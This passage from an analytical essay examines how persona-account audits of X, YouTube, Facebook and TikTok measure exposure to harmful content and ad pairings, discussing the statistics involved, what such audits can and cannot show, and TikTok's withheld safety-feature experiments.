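The number of ads the account viewed would restore most of the lost information. If the six ads in the article came from 600 that the account received, 1% of its ads had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts, but if they came from 60,000, only 0.01% had. X gave the account's hourly ads only as a multiple of a typical user's, without the number of hours or the typical user's total, so the number viewed can't be calculated from its allegations either.

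### A percentage of what?

X's figure of 0.0000009090909 percent is probably an upper limit calculated from two round numbers, rather than a precise measurement. According to the statement reproduced by Townhall, fewer than 50 of the 5.5 billion ad impressions that day were next to the posts featured in the article. Dividing 50 by 5.5 billion gives 0.00000090909 percent.

The numerator of this fraction covers only the posts in the article, so it leaves out ads next to any other pro-Nazi post that day. X also claimed that 99% of its measured placements met the industry's minimum standard, which means about 1% didn't, roughly a million times the share in the headline figure. Applied to all 5.5 billion impressions, that rate would mean 55 million failures a day, although the measured placements may not have been typical and many of the failures may have had nothing to do with Nazis.

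X reports on *Brand Safety*, its page for advertisers, that posts violating its rules received less than 0.1% of all post impressions. This count would also miss most of what Hananoki found, because X judged that only one of the nine posts in his article had broken its rules.

The denominator matters as much. X divided by all its ad impressions, most of which presumably go to people who never see neo-Nazi posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 users follow extremist accounts, that each sees 100 ads a day, and that 1 in 1,000 of those ads appears next to an extremist post. Together, these users would see 1,000 pairings a day, which is about 0.00002% of 5.5 billion impressions but 0.1% of the million ads served to them. About 950 of the 10,000 would see at least one pairing on a given day, and about 95% would see at least one over 30 days.

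Both percentages are correct. Dividing by all impressions shows how much of X's advertising is affected, while dividing by the ads served to people who follow extremists shows what such a person can expect to see. If X gained ten million users who followed only football clubs, the first percentage would fall without any change in what followers of extremists see.

An advertiser would want to divide the number of pairings by its own impressions. After the Reels test, Meta offered something close to this when it told companies it would pay for an outside service to measure how often their ads appeared beside content they considered unacceptable. X has the data for all these calculations, but in its complaint it gave the one that makes the pairings look rarest.

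### What an auditor should publish

X's remaining charges concern what Media Matters told its readers. The article includes the screenshots and the statement "We recently found ads", but X is right that it omits the follow list, the number of ads and any description of the account. The headline phrase "has been placing ads" also suggests a continuing practice, and a reader could easily have concluded that ordinary users were seeing the same thing.

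When an audit publishes only its successful cases, readers can't estimate how often the problem occurs, because they can't see the failures. That selection doesn't affect whether the six ads appeared where the screenshots show them, and X conceded that they did. Carusone denied that Media Matters had cherry-picked its data. Media Matters lists at least fourteen articles it published between February and November 2023 about ads beside hateful content on X, eleven of them by Hananoki. It also cites earlier reports by The Washington Post and others that, it says, didn't rely on its research. So many examples make a one-off glitch unlikely, but they don't show how often ads appear beside such content.

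Hiding the method also meant that Shellenberger and Gutentag had to guess at the set-up. They used a new account, while Hananoki's was more than three years old. If the method had been properly described, their attempt could have been a real test of his result.

| Charge | Effect on "pairings are typical" | Effect on "pairings can occur" | Disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative follows | Defeats it | None, if the claim is about users with similar follows | The follow list, and results from an account that follows no brands |
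| Excessive refreshing | Defeats it unless the auditor reports a rate | None | The number of ads viewed and the rule for stopping |
| Selective reporting | Defeats it | None, if the examples are genuine | Every session, including those with no pairing |
| Undisclosed method | Leaves readers unable to assess it | None here, because X confirmed the pairings | The account's age and settings, the dates, and uncropped recordings |

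Complete disclosure would let readers see which users the result might apply to and how strong the evidence is for those users, though an account that follows 30 extremists and brands would still not represent a typical user.

Audits should report null results in as much detail as hits. If an account received 3,000 ads with no pairings, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be doubtful, because that rate would produce no pairings in only about 5% of such runs. An advertiser could use that figure, and X could cite it in its defence.

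The follow list is the one item an auditor might have good reason to withhold, because publishing it would direct readers to neo-Nazi accounts. Media Matters could have given the list to X and other researchers on request, and put the remaining details in a paragraph below the screenshots.

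## The case that persona accounts show what is possible but not how common it is

Several of the academics who run or study persona accounts take a position between the campaigners and the platforms. They think an account can prove that a platform will show certain material to a user who behaves in a certain way, but can't show how many people behave that way or whether the material hurt any of them. Answering those questions requires evidence from real people or from the platform's own records.

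The share of users who meet a given exposure, its prevalence, can be written as a sum over every kind of behaviour *b*:

prevalence = Σ P(*b*) × P(exposure | *b*).

P(*b*) is the share of users who behave in way *b*, and P(exposure | *b*) is the chance that such a user is exposed. A persona account helps estimate P(exposure | *b*) but not P(*b*). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Response to dieting videos | Share of users | Chance of a feed dominated by them | Contribution to prevalence |
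|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and likes every one | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Watches about half | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Scrolls past most of them | 94.5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| **All users** | 100% | | 2.3% |

An auditor whose accounts all liked every dieting video would find the exposure in 80% of the accounts. That rate is correct for users who behave this way, but the prevalence across the platform is 2.3%. The auditor would also miss most of the people affected, because about five in six of them respond to dieting videos less eagerly than the accounts did.

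The calculation works only if some real people behave like the accounts, and the three positions disagree on this point. Auditors themselves have doubts about how realistic the accounts are. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes simulated behaviour as often "very artificial and unrealistic". *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which collected 36,971 videos, notes that its accounts had no friends, used a single device and carried nothing over between sessions beyond what the researchers had scripted. Solarova's team, which audited TikTok's ads to minors, warned that new accounts may not reflect how TikTok treats people with long histories.

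### 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube

Political videos on YouTube are a good test case because researchers have studied them with scripted accounts, with real browsing records and with a mix of the two. These studies all predate 2025, so they describe an older version of YouTube.

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five ideological groups, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened one of those videos and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The researchers counted how many recommendations came from 4,150 channels that earlier studies had listed as politically problematic. The lists were broad and included socialist and religious conservative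 channels as well as QAnon and white identitarian ones.

These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, the highest share the team found. Yet 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one, because small chances add up, as they do for an account that keeps refreshing its ads. For example, 20 independent chances of 2% each give about a 33% chance of at least one hit.

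The researchers had kept the listed channels out of the training videos, so YouTube introduced them. This is strong evidence that the exposure can happen.

The paper also says that 36.1% of "users" encountered problematic recommendations, which is a much bigger claim. The difference between the puppets' politics and those of YouTube's audience would have little effect on this figure. It was 32% for the left and centre puppets and 40% for the very-right ones, so any mixture of the five groups would fall within that range. The puppets' behaviour matters far more, because every puppet watched whatever YouTube put next, 20 times in a row, while a person might stop after two videos or search for something else. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

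Studies of real browsing records had suggested otherwise. People's viewing of radical channels didn't rise on average over months or during a long session, and it correlated with what they read elsewhere on the web. But those records include only what people watched, not the YouTube recommendations they ignored.

### Bots that copy a real person first

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They drew 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans in a panel run by the measurement company Nielsen, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 had a far-right news diet. Only 1.12% of the histories in the sample they drew from were far-right, so the researchers deliberately included far more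 of them than a random draw would have.

For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched. At that point YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account, the control, went on to the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule:

- take the top video in the sidebar
- take a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar
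- take a random video from the first 15 on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

preference = (partisanship of the control's videos) − (partisanship of the rule-following account's videos).

A positive result means the person's own choices were more partisan than what YouTube would have served. The result was positive under all three rules and grew with the amount of far-right video in the person's history. The estimated baseline gap ranged from 0.016 to 0.047, on a scale where one standard deviation was 0.08. There was little difference for centrist viewers.

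A further experiment tested how quickly YouTube stops recommending videos based on an old interest. Accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist would watch. After 30 to 40 of these new videos, far-right recommendations had essentially disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference in the sidebar. For harms that accumulate, this persistence may matter more than the average, because someone who has decided to stop watching a certain kind of video may keep seeing it every time they open the site.

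Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences determine what they see more than YouTube's recommendations do. The experiment supports this for the contrast it measured, but the control account's behavior doesn't reflect preference alone. Some of the videos it played were ones the panelists had originally picked from YouTube's recommendations, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the calculation attributes to the panelists.

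A recommender can also show someone less of something than they would choose and still show them too much. Suppose a girl with an eating disorder would pick 40 dieting videos on her own and the recommender gives her 30. By this measure the recommender has a moderating effect, even though 30 dieting videos may still be too many for her.

The result applies to YouTube after its 2019 changes, which the company said had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The team ran the accounts in early 2023 and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Their test runs also showed that recommendations relate to viewing history differently for logged-out accounts than for logged-in ones. This is a reason for caution about Haroon and colleagues' puppets, which were logged out because YouTube requires a phone number to open an account and getting numbers for 100,000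 accounts was impractical.

### Why audits and usage data disagree

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to offer an explanation for why so few people seem to reach extreme videos through recommendations, if recommendations lean towards such videos. The simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five political topics. The two extreme topics appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, based on what similar users had consumed.

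In one run, users picked at random from the 20 recommended items, much as a simple bot does. The recommender offered them more and more of the extreme topics, whatever they had started with. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps.

In the other run, users favoured the items they valued. The researchers compared what these users consumed with what they would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender. For the extreme topics, consumption never exceeded that baseline, and on average it was lower. The same recommender could therefore appear to increase consumption of extreme topics in an audit but reduce it in a study of usage logs. The mechanism depends on how niche a topic is, not how extreme, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that harmless videos about Japanese carpentry might show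 the same pattern.

They compare the model to an "existence proof". It shows that one simple set-up can produce both findings, but they didn't fit it to YouTube or try a range of settings. The audits and the usage studies could therefore both be right, but the model can't be used to estimate how far a given audit overstates what people see.

The model also keeps each simulated user's tastes fixed. This matters a great deal for harmful combinations, because the worry about a teenager's feed is partly that it changes what she wants to watch. The people most at risk are also often those drawn to the niche material. In the second run, users who had started with far-right items still received far-right recommendations at roughly the same rate as in the first.

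More recent work with real users' histories fits the general pattern. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) ran standard recommendation algorithms on people's past film ratings and fan-fiction reading, and counted recommended items that carried a content warning, such as gore. The personalized algorithms amplified these items least. For films, a simple list of the most popular titles amplified them most. These were offline tests of textbook algorithms that counted each warning separately, so they don't show what a live feed does with a run of similar items. The results still weaken the assumption that more personalization always means more exposure.

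### Problematic ads in real people's Facebook feeds

The best evidence of how unevenly ads are distributed comes from studies of real users. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) recruited Facebook users between late 2021 and 2022 and had them install a browser extension that recorded every ad in their desktop news feed for three months. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 contributed enough ads to be included. Human annotators sorted 32,587 of the ads into categories, and participants answered monthly surveys about ads they had been shown.

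The researchers called an ad problematic if it belonged to a category that participants disliked significantly more than ordinary ads. The four such categories were deceptive ads, clickbait, products that Facebook's rules appear to prohibit, and sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. About 10% of the median participant's ads were problematic, but for some participants the share was more than three times as high.

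Deceptive ads were the most concentrated. The table shows how few participants accounted for 80% of the times an ad of each kind appeared.

| Kind of ad | Participants who received 80% of them | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 45% |
| Healthcare | 47 | 36% |
| Deceptive | 36 | 27% |

The row for neutral ads is needed because some people use Facebook more and see more of everything. Deceptive ads were much more concentrated than neutral ads.

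Advertisers caused some of this by targeting particular groups, so Ali and colleagues also looked separately at ads set to the default audience of all adults in the United States. Among these ads, the problematic share was still 7.7 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones. Facebook's delivery system is the most likely cause because the advertisers hadn't targeted anyone more narrowly, although the researchers couldn't see how much each advertiser had spent.

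Persona accounts couldn't have produced the figure of 36 people in 132, because an auditor decides how many accounts of each type to open, and the spread of results reflects that decision. Persona accounts could add a cleaner test of the age effect, using pairs like those in the TikTok ad audit.

Ali and colleagues also didn't investigate harms that depend on an ad's context, which matter most for this subject. They can say that weight-loss ads reached some people more than others, but not whether those ads appeared beside dieting posts.

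### Exposure is not injury

A persona account, however realistically it behaves, provides evidence only of what a platform delivers. It cannot show whether that content harms people, because a program feels nothing even after watching 1,000 videos about self-harm. Any claim about harm therefore needs other evidence. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyse whether the recommendations changed anyone's attitudes or behaviour.

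Persona accounts do not measure the central quantity for a harmful combination, which is how much more harm its parts do together than separately. In the earlier example, a persona account can establish that a platform shows the dieting feed and the weight-loss ad to the same user, but not whether their joint harm is 5 or only 2, the sum of their separate harms.

Surveys come somewhat closer than persona accounts to showing how common harm is. Ali and colleagues' participants disliked 49% of the deceptive ads they rated and 29% of the neutral ones. But dislike is a poor measure of harm, because victims of a successful scam don't recognize it. Earlier research that Ali and colleagues cite is more telling. In it, people with a history of eating disorders, dieting or body stigma reported emotional and physical harm from weight-loss ads. This is evidence from real people that combining certain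 content with a vulnerable user can be harmful, but it doesn't show how many such people Facebook shows the ads to.

Correlations, such as the one in Meta's survey of teenagers, can't separate cause from effect. Doing that requires giving randomly chosen people a different feed and seeing how they fare. Outsiders can rarely do this at scale, although platforms change the feeds of randomly chosen users all the time.

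### TikTok's experiments with safety features

One such experiment came to light in 2026. In 2021, TikTok changed its "For You" feed to keep users from getting too many videos of one category in a row. TikTok was trying to prevent a harmful combination, which 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026) describes as videos that are harmless individually but riskier when they accumulate.

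When TikTok made its feed safer, it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year, according to a confidential company document reported by Bloomberg. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky".

The group included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. In its March 2023 document, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rule, and almost 10% broke the rules. Even if moderators had caught every violation, he would still have been shown roughly 5,500 permitted videos with such themes.

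These figures come from the company's own count and show accumulation in a real person's feed, which no persona account could have shown. They don't establish that the feed caused his death. A boy already in distress might have lingered on such videos, and there is no comparison case.

The experiment could have compared harm among users with and without the feature. Suppose, with invented rates, that one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm in a year without the feature and that the feature prevents a tenth of those cases. There would be 1,500 cases among the 15 million users without it and 1,350 among the same number with it. Chance would typically shift that difference of 150 by only about 40, so TikTok could detect the effect if it had some way to learn who had been harmed. A panel of 132 people would almost certainly contain no cases. Because the feature targeted runs of similar videos,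 the comparison would come close to measuring the harm of accumulation itself. However, TikTok reportedly set out to measure engagement.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and later added a 2023 experiment to her complaint, in a version unsealed in October 2026. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the allegation that thousands of users, including children, turned on a tool called "Algo Refresh" to reset their recommendations and received a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working tool to study time on the site and ad revenue. The complaint quotes a product manager who objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

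TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the company confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. It also said it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, to understand how they work in the real world.

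Withholding an improvement from some users is a standard way to learn whether it works, so a control group doesn't by itself show bad faith. TikTok's denial is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the 2021 change. Either the new feed protected users from something, and those without it went unprotected, or it protected nobody and wasn't much of a safety feature. TikTok may have data that would show which is true, but outsiders have learned of the tests only through a leak and a lawsuit. Two US senators asked the company in August 2026 to release the full document and explain why it had included minors, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

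### What is wrong with evidence from real users

Campaigners who are told to use real data instead can reasonably reply that the data is hard to get and that the people who matter most are often missing from it.

Volunteers differ from other users. Ali and colleagues worked hard to recruit a balanced panel, but 61% of their active participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 33% in the census figures they used. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analysed feeds from 806 Twitter users in February 2023, of whom 76.7% leaned left. They corrected for this by matching the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, which excluded more than half the sample.

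That dataset also holds two feeds from the same real user at the same moment, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm and one in chronological order, so no simulation was needed. Elon Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. But the data contains no ads, so it contains no pairings either.

Matching can't make up for the absence of people who never signed up. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that heavy viewers of problematic content are rare and unlikely to volunteer for a study. If 1.12% of users had a far-right viewing history, as in their sample, a panel of 132 would be expected to include one or two. Morosini and colleagues note that researchers also can't give a volunteer a different past.

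Data donation, in which users pass on the records that a platform holds about them, avoids some of these problems but adds another. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used TikTok histories that 347 people had obtained under European data-protection law and donated, covering 9.2 million views of 4.9 million videos. By the time researchers looked the videos up, about 800,000 (16%) had been deleted or made private. These probably included some of the worst, since TikTok deletes videos that break its rules. A persona account can avoid this loss by saving each video as it appears.

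Platforms also offer data to researchers directly through programs that European law now requires. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used sock puppets to check how complete that data is. One account used Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US election, and another used TikTok's "For You" feed before the 2025 German election. The researchers then searched the platforms' research tools for the more than 4,000 posts the accounts had been shown. Up to about half of the posts were missing, along with up to about 83% of the accompanying information. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only one account per platform and the feeds were full of politics. Both companies have also since revised what they provide.

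Even complete research data of this kind would describe the posts on a platform but not the order in which one person saw them. Some platforms also ask to see a researcher's draft before publication. Persona accounts at least don't depend on the goodwill of the company under study.

### Matching accounts to donors

Settling the question would take both accounts that imitate real users and records of what those users were recommended, and two of these studies each had only one of these. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts realistic histories, but the Nielsen records didn't include what YouTube had recommended to the panelists, so nobody could check whether the accounts were recommended the same videos. Vombatkere and colleagues had donors' TikTok histories and ran five bots for comparison, but instead of imitating the donors, the bots watched or skipped each of 1,000 videos by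 fixed probabilities, such as a coin flip.

A decisive study would combine records from real users with persona accounts. Volunteers would install software that records everything a platform shows them, including what they ignore. For each volunteer, the researchers would open accounts with the same stated age, gender and location and use them to repeat the volunteer's viewing as soon as possible, because the algorithm would be different months later. They would then compare the platform's recommendations to the accounts with its recommendations to the volunteer. A separate set of accounts would follow an ordinary audit script, such as liking every video on a topic.

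Suppose 6% of the recommendations to a group of anxious teenagers were harmful. If the matched accounts got 5% and the scripted accounts got 25%, then accounts can reproduce a real feed and the script caused the exaggeration. If the matched accounts got only 1%, something they lack, such as friends or years of history, must have a large effect, and persona audits could be understating the problem. Auditors could use either result to correct their figures for users who never volunteer, provided those users' feeds respond to behaviour in the same way.

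Recruiting through eating-disorder clinics would bring in some of the people open calls miss. These volunteers could also provide evidence of injury. Researchers could give a random half of them a version of Li and colleagues' downranking software that targets runs of similar videos, and periodically ask everyone how they were doing. This would be a small, consensual version of the experiment TikTok ran on 15 million people.

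## Can an audit prove that the combination or the personalization is to blame?

Matched accounts would show whether a persona's feed resembles a real user's, but not what produced it. Suppose an account posing as an anxious teenage girl gets a weight-loss ad directly below a dieting video. The platform may have reacted to her stated age or to the videos she lingered on. The advertiser may have paid to reach girls like her, or to appear beside dieting videos regardless of who is watching. Or the ad and the video may have appeared together by chance. Before blaming personalization, an auditor has to rule out the other explanations, mostly by comparing accounts.

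### Separating signals from behaviour

Morosini and colleagues give this comparison an exact form. As before, *S* stands for the signals a platform can see or infer. The behavioural policy, π, is the rule by which an account chooses an action for each post. The outcome, *Y*, is any summary of the resulting feed, such as the share of toxic posts. The effect of changing the signal from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

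E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π],

where E means the average over many runs. The policy is the same in both terms, so only the signal can explain a difference. Ordinary audits compare different kinds of user, whose behaviour differs along with their details. They estimate

E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π₁] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π₀],

which mixes the platform's response to the signal with its response to the behaviour.

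The table gives invented shares of dieting videos in the feeds of a 16-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man. An auditor can fill in every cell by also running her habits under his details and his habits under hers.

| | Her details | His details |
|---|---|---|
| **Her habits** | 12% | 10% |
| **His habits** | 4% | 4% |

Her details add two percentage points for somebody with her habits and nothing for somebody with his. Morosini and colleagues call the effect of a signal "policy-conditional" because it can depend on the policy. But an ordinary audit would measure only the 12% and the 4%, and might report that the platform sends teenage girls three times as many dieting videos.

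Personas that follow the same policy can still act differently because they see different posts. If X shows more angry posts to an account with an older stated age, and the persona opens the replies to those posts, X may then show it even more of them. The measured effect includes this feedback. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know what a user ends up seeing, but it can't separate X's initial response to the stated age from the feedback that followed.

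An auditor can do all of this without a language model. Scripted accounts can follow the same rule under different birth dates, as the TikTok accounts did in the audit of ads to minors. A language model lets the auditor test more varied behaviour, and Morosini and colleagues argue that any constant bias in its choices cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona.

### What X did with age, gender and location

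Morosini and colleagues planned to use 1,120 accounts on X, but verification failures left them with 826. They collected over 200,000 observations of posts from these accounts. Each account had eight sessions a day, four on the algorithmic "For You" feed and four on the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers measured how much more of a given kind of content appeared in "For You" than in "Following", then tested whether changing the account's age, gender or location altered that gap.

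Averaged over the 14 personas, the signals mostly had no detectable effect on the gap. The team estimated 18 effects, one for each of three signals on each of six kinds of content. Two passed the usual 5% threshold: an older stated age raised the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered it for polarizing posts by 1.6. Neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. These results don't rule out real effects. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a male name on political content ran from −1.45 to +3.25 points. X also had to infer gender from the display name, so a null result for gender could mean that X didn't infer it.

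More effects appeared when the personas were analyzed separately. Of 252 effects, 26 passed the 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six kinds of content. The same change of signal could raise exposure for one persona and lower it for another, so the effects cancelled in the average. An average can therefore hide a harmful combination that affects only users with a particular history. But with about 15 accounts for each persona and condition, the individual estimates are weak, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. An auditor who searches 14 personas for an effect will usually find one. The evidence would be much more convincing if the auditor named the persona in advance and tested for the effect on new accounts.

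The personas also behaved oddly, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. X may treat an older or younger user differently when that user behaves more like a person.

Comparing X's two feeds helps to separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of personalization. The share of right-leaning posts was higher in the "For You" feed than in the "Following" feed, by 22% for left-leaning personas and 25% for right-leaning ones. The algorithm seems to have favoured these posts for both groups, so tailoring to the user's politics is a poor explanation. The share of toxic posts was 80% higher in the "For You" feed for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones, so that effect did depend on the user. Both comparisons cover everything that changes when a user switches feeds, including the posts "For You" adds from accounts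 the user doesn't follow.

### Counting accounts instead of posts

Two accounts that do the same thing can get different feeds. For *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 56 TikTok accounts in March and April 2026 and made two copies of each. Two of them belonged to "Jacob", a 26-year-old who only scrolled. Ads made up 26.0% of the 1,400 videos in one copy's feed and 20.2% of the 1,196 in the other's.

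A standard test that treats every video as an independent observation gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for that gap, even though the two accounts had the same set-up. The test fails because videos in one feed share a history. An early like, or an advertiser's decision to target one account, can affect hundreds of later slots. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, since the team ran accounts with different behaviours at the same time but apparently didn't do this for the two copies. Across the 16 pairs in the first of the team's two experiments, the average gap was 2.6 percentage points. An effect should exceed this noise floor before anyone attributes it to personalization.

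*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), a study of Google's ads, offers a good solution. Its unit of analysis is the simulated user. The experimenter randomly assigns each simulated user to a treatment, compares the two groups, and then shuffles the group labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) explains that this permutation test suits a black box because it needs no assumption about how the system picks ads. This is helpful because Google appeared to move simulated users between pools of ads over time, a pattern few auditors would have thought to model.

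Sabri and colleagues also analysed their results by account and found that accounts that liked or shared videos got significantly more ads than those that only scrolled. Accounts on the cheapest phone had an ad share of 33.9%, compared with 29.1% on the most expensive. With 24 accounts, the trend across phone prices wasn't statistically significant.

### How much three pairs of accounts can show

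The TikTok audit of ads to minors drew its main conclusions from six accounts. The table gives the counts that support those conclusions. As before, the profiling effect is measured by comparing each account with others of the same age but different interests.

| Account | Formal ads on its topic | Profiling effect (points) | Disclosed and undisclosed ads on its topic | Profiling effect (points) |
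|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 1 of 21 | −24 | 136 of 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, age 21 | 2 of 6 | +16 | 154 of 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, age 17 | none shown | – | 40 of 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, age 20 | 58 of 301 | +10 | 214 of 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, age 16 | 3 of 7 | +33 | 41 of 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, age 21 | 49 of 208 | +14 | 82 of 93 | +87 |

The finding that TikTok doesn't profile minors in formal ads rests on 28 ads, four of which matched the account's interest. For adults, 21% of formal ads matched. If the rate were the same for minors, four or fewer matches in 28 would turn up about a quarter of the time, even if the ads were independent. The gaming girl's three matches in seven ads passed Solarova and colleagues' significance test, though they rightly say the numbers are too small for a reliable inference. An exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives a p-value of about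 0.08. The data are consistent with TikTok obeying the law, but they could easily have looked the same if it didn't.

The audit gives better evidence that TikTok shows minors fewer formal ads. The three minors got 28 in total, and the three adults got 515. But in the pair interested in beauty, the 16-year-old got more than the 21-year-old, with 21 ads compared to 6.

Profiling was five to eight times stronger in minors' disclosed and undisclosed ads than in adults' formal ads, but the two groups of ads differ in both the viewers' age and the kind of advertising. Adults' disclosed and undisclosed ads also matched their interests closely, with effects of 60 to 87 points, against 84 to 93 for minors. Most of the gap therefore comes from the kind of ad.

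A likely reason is that TikTok recommends influencers' promotional videos the same way as any other video. The accounts liked every on-topic video they were shown, so their feeds probably filled up with that topic. Solarova and colleagues don't report what share of the videos without advertising were on topic. If that share was also about 93% for the gaming girl, her ads were no more personalized than the rest of her feed. That would still support the researchers' legal point that commercial content reaches minors through profiling, but it wouldn't show that TikTok or the advertisers had singled her out for ads.

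Three pairs of accounts are enough to show that seeding an interest caused the matching ads, but too few to support another of the study's claims. The published p-values, which are below 0.001, treat each ad as a separate observation. If each account is one observation instead, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the three interests to the three minors, and six ways for the three adults. The true assignment fits the ads best in both groups, which gives a p-value of 1/36, or about 0.03. The effects are also very large.

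When testing age, an auditor can only swap the age labels within each pair, so three pairs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. The minor had the larger effect in all three pairs, but the p-value is 1/8. To get below 5%, the auditor would need at least five pairs, with the minor having the larger effect in every one.

### A test for pairings

None of these studies measured whether particular ads appeared beside particular videos. An auditor could do so by going through a feed slot by slot. Suppose risky videos hold 20% of the slots and ads for a risky product fill 10%. If the two have nothing to do with each other, a risky video should come immediately before a risky ad in

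0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02,

or 2% of positions. If the auditor finds 5%, the lift is 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5, which means the pairing occurs two and a half times as often as chance predicts.

A lift above 1 has several possible causes, one of which is pooling accounts. Suppose one account's feed has 40% risky videos and 20% risky ads, while another's has neither. If ads are placed at random, 8% of positions in the first feed pair a risky video with a risky ad. Averaged over both accounts, the feeds contain 20% risky videos, 10% risky ads and 4% pairings, for a lift of 2. This lift arises because the platform sent the risky videos and the risky ads to the same account, not because it placed them next to each other deliberately.

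That is a form of personalization too, and probably a common one. Sabri and colleagues found that the ordinary videos an account interacted with predicted its ad topics better than the price of its phone did. But this form of personalization calls for a different remedy from deliberate placement. Keeping risky ads a few slots away from risky videos would break up the pairings, but the same person would still see just as many of both.

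To test placement itself, the auditor should calculate the lift separately for each account. A good baseline is to keep the videos and ad slots where they are and shuffle that account's ads among its slots many times. The auditor should shuffle ads only within short stretches of a session. Sabri and colleagues found that TikTok showed a higher share of ads as accounts watched more, and risky videos may also become more common over time. If both increase late in a session, they will appear together more often even without any attempt to match them.

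The auditor then compares the persona account's lift with a control account's. If both are 2.5, whatever puts the ads beside the videos affects everybody. For example, the advertiser might have bought space next to dieting videos. If the persona's lift is 2.5 and the control's is close to 1, the persona's history or signals must matter.

The auditor also needs to report the raw rate of pairings, because two accounts can have the same lift but very different exposure. If 2% of the videos and 1% of the ads in the control's feed are risky, a lift of 2.5 means that pairings appear in only 0.05% of positions. The persona account, with the same lift but pairings in 5% of positions, gets a hundred times as many.

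When the persona's lift is higher, it is still unclear whether the ad system responded to the video in the previous slot or to the account having just watched it to the end. A scripted account can separate these explanations by randomly either watching each risky video to the end or skipping it at once. If risky ads follow only the watched videos, the account's behaviour triggers them, but if they follow skipped videos just as often, the trigger is more likely to be the video itself.

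### What a null result rules out

Suppose ten accounts each view 500 items, and none of the 5,000 items forms a pairing. A common rule of thumb is that an auditor who sees no events in *n* independent observations can rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that limit would be 0.06%.

But the items aren't independent. The intra-account correlation measures how much more alike two items from the same account are than two from different accounts, on a scale where 0 means no more alike and 1 means identical. If it is 0.05, the 5,000 items carry as much information as

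5,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 193

independent ones. The result then rules out only rates above about 1.6%, which leaves room for eight pairings in every 500 items.

| Accounts | Items per account | Equivalent independent items | Zero pairings rules out rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 193 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 1,449 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,927 | 0.16% |

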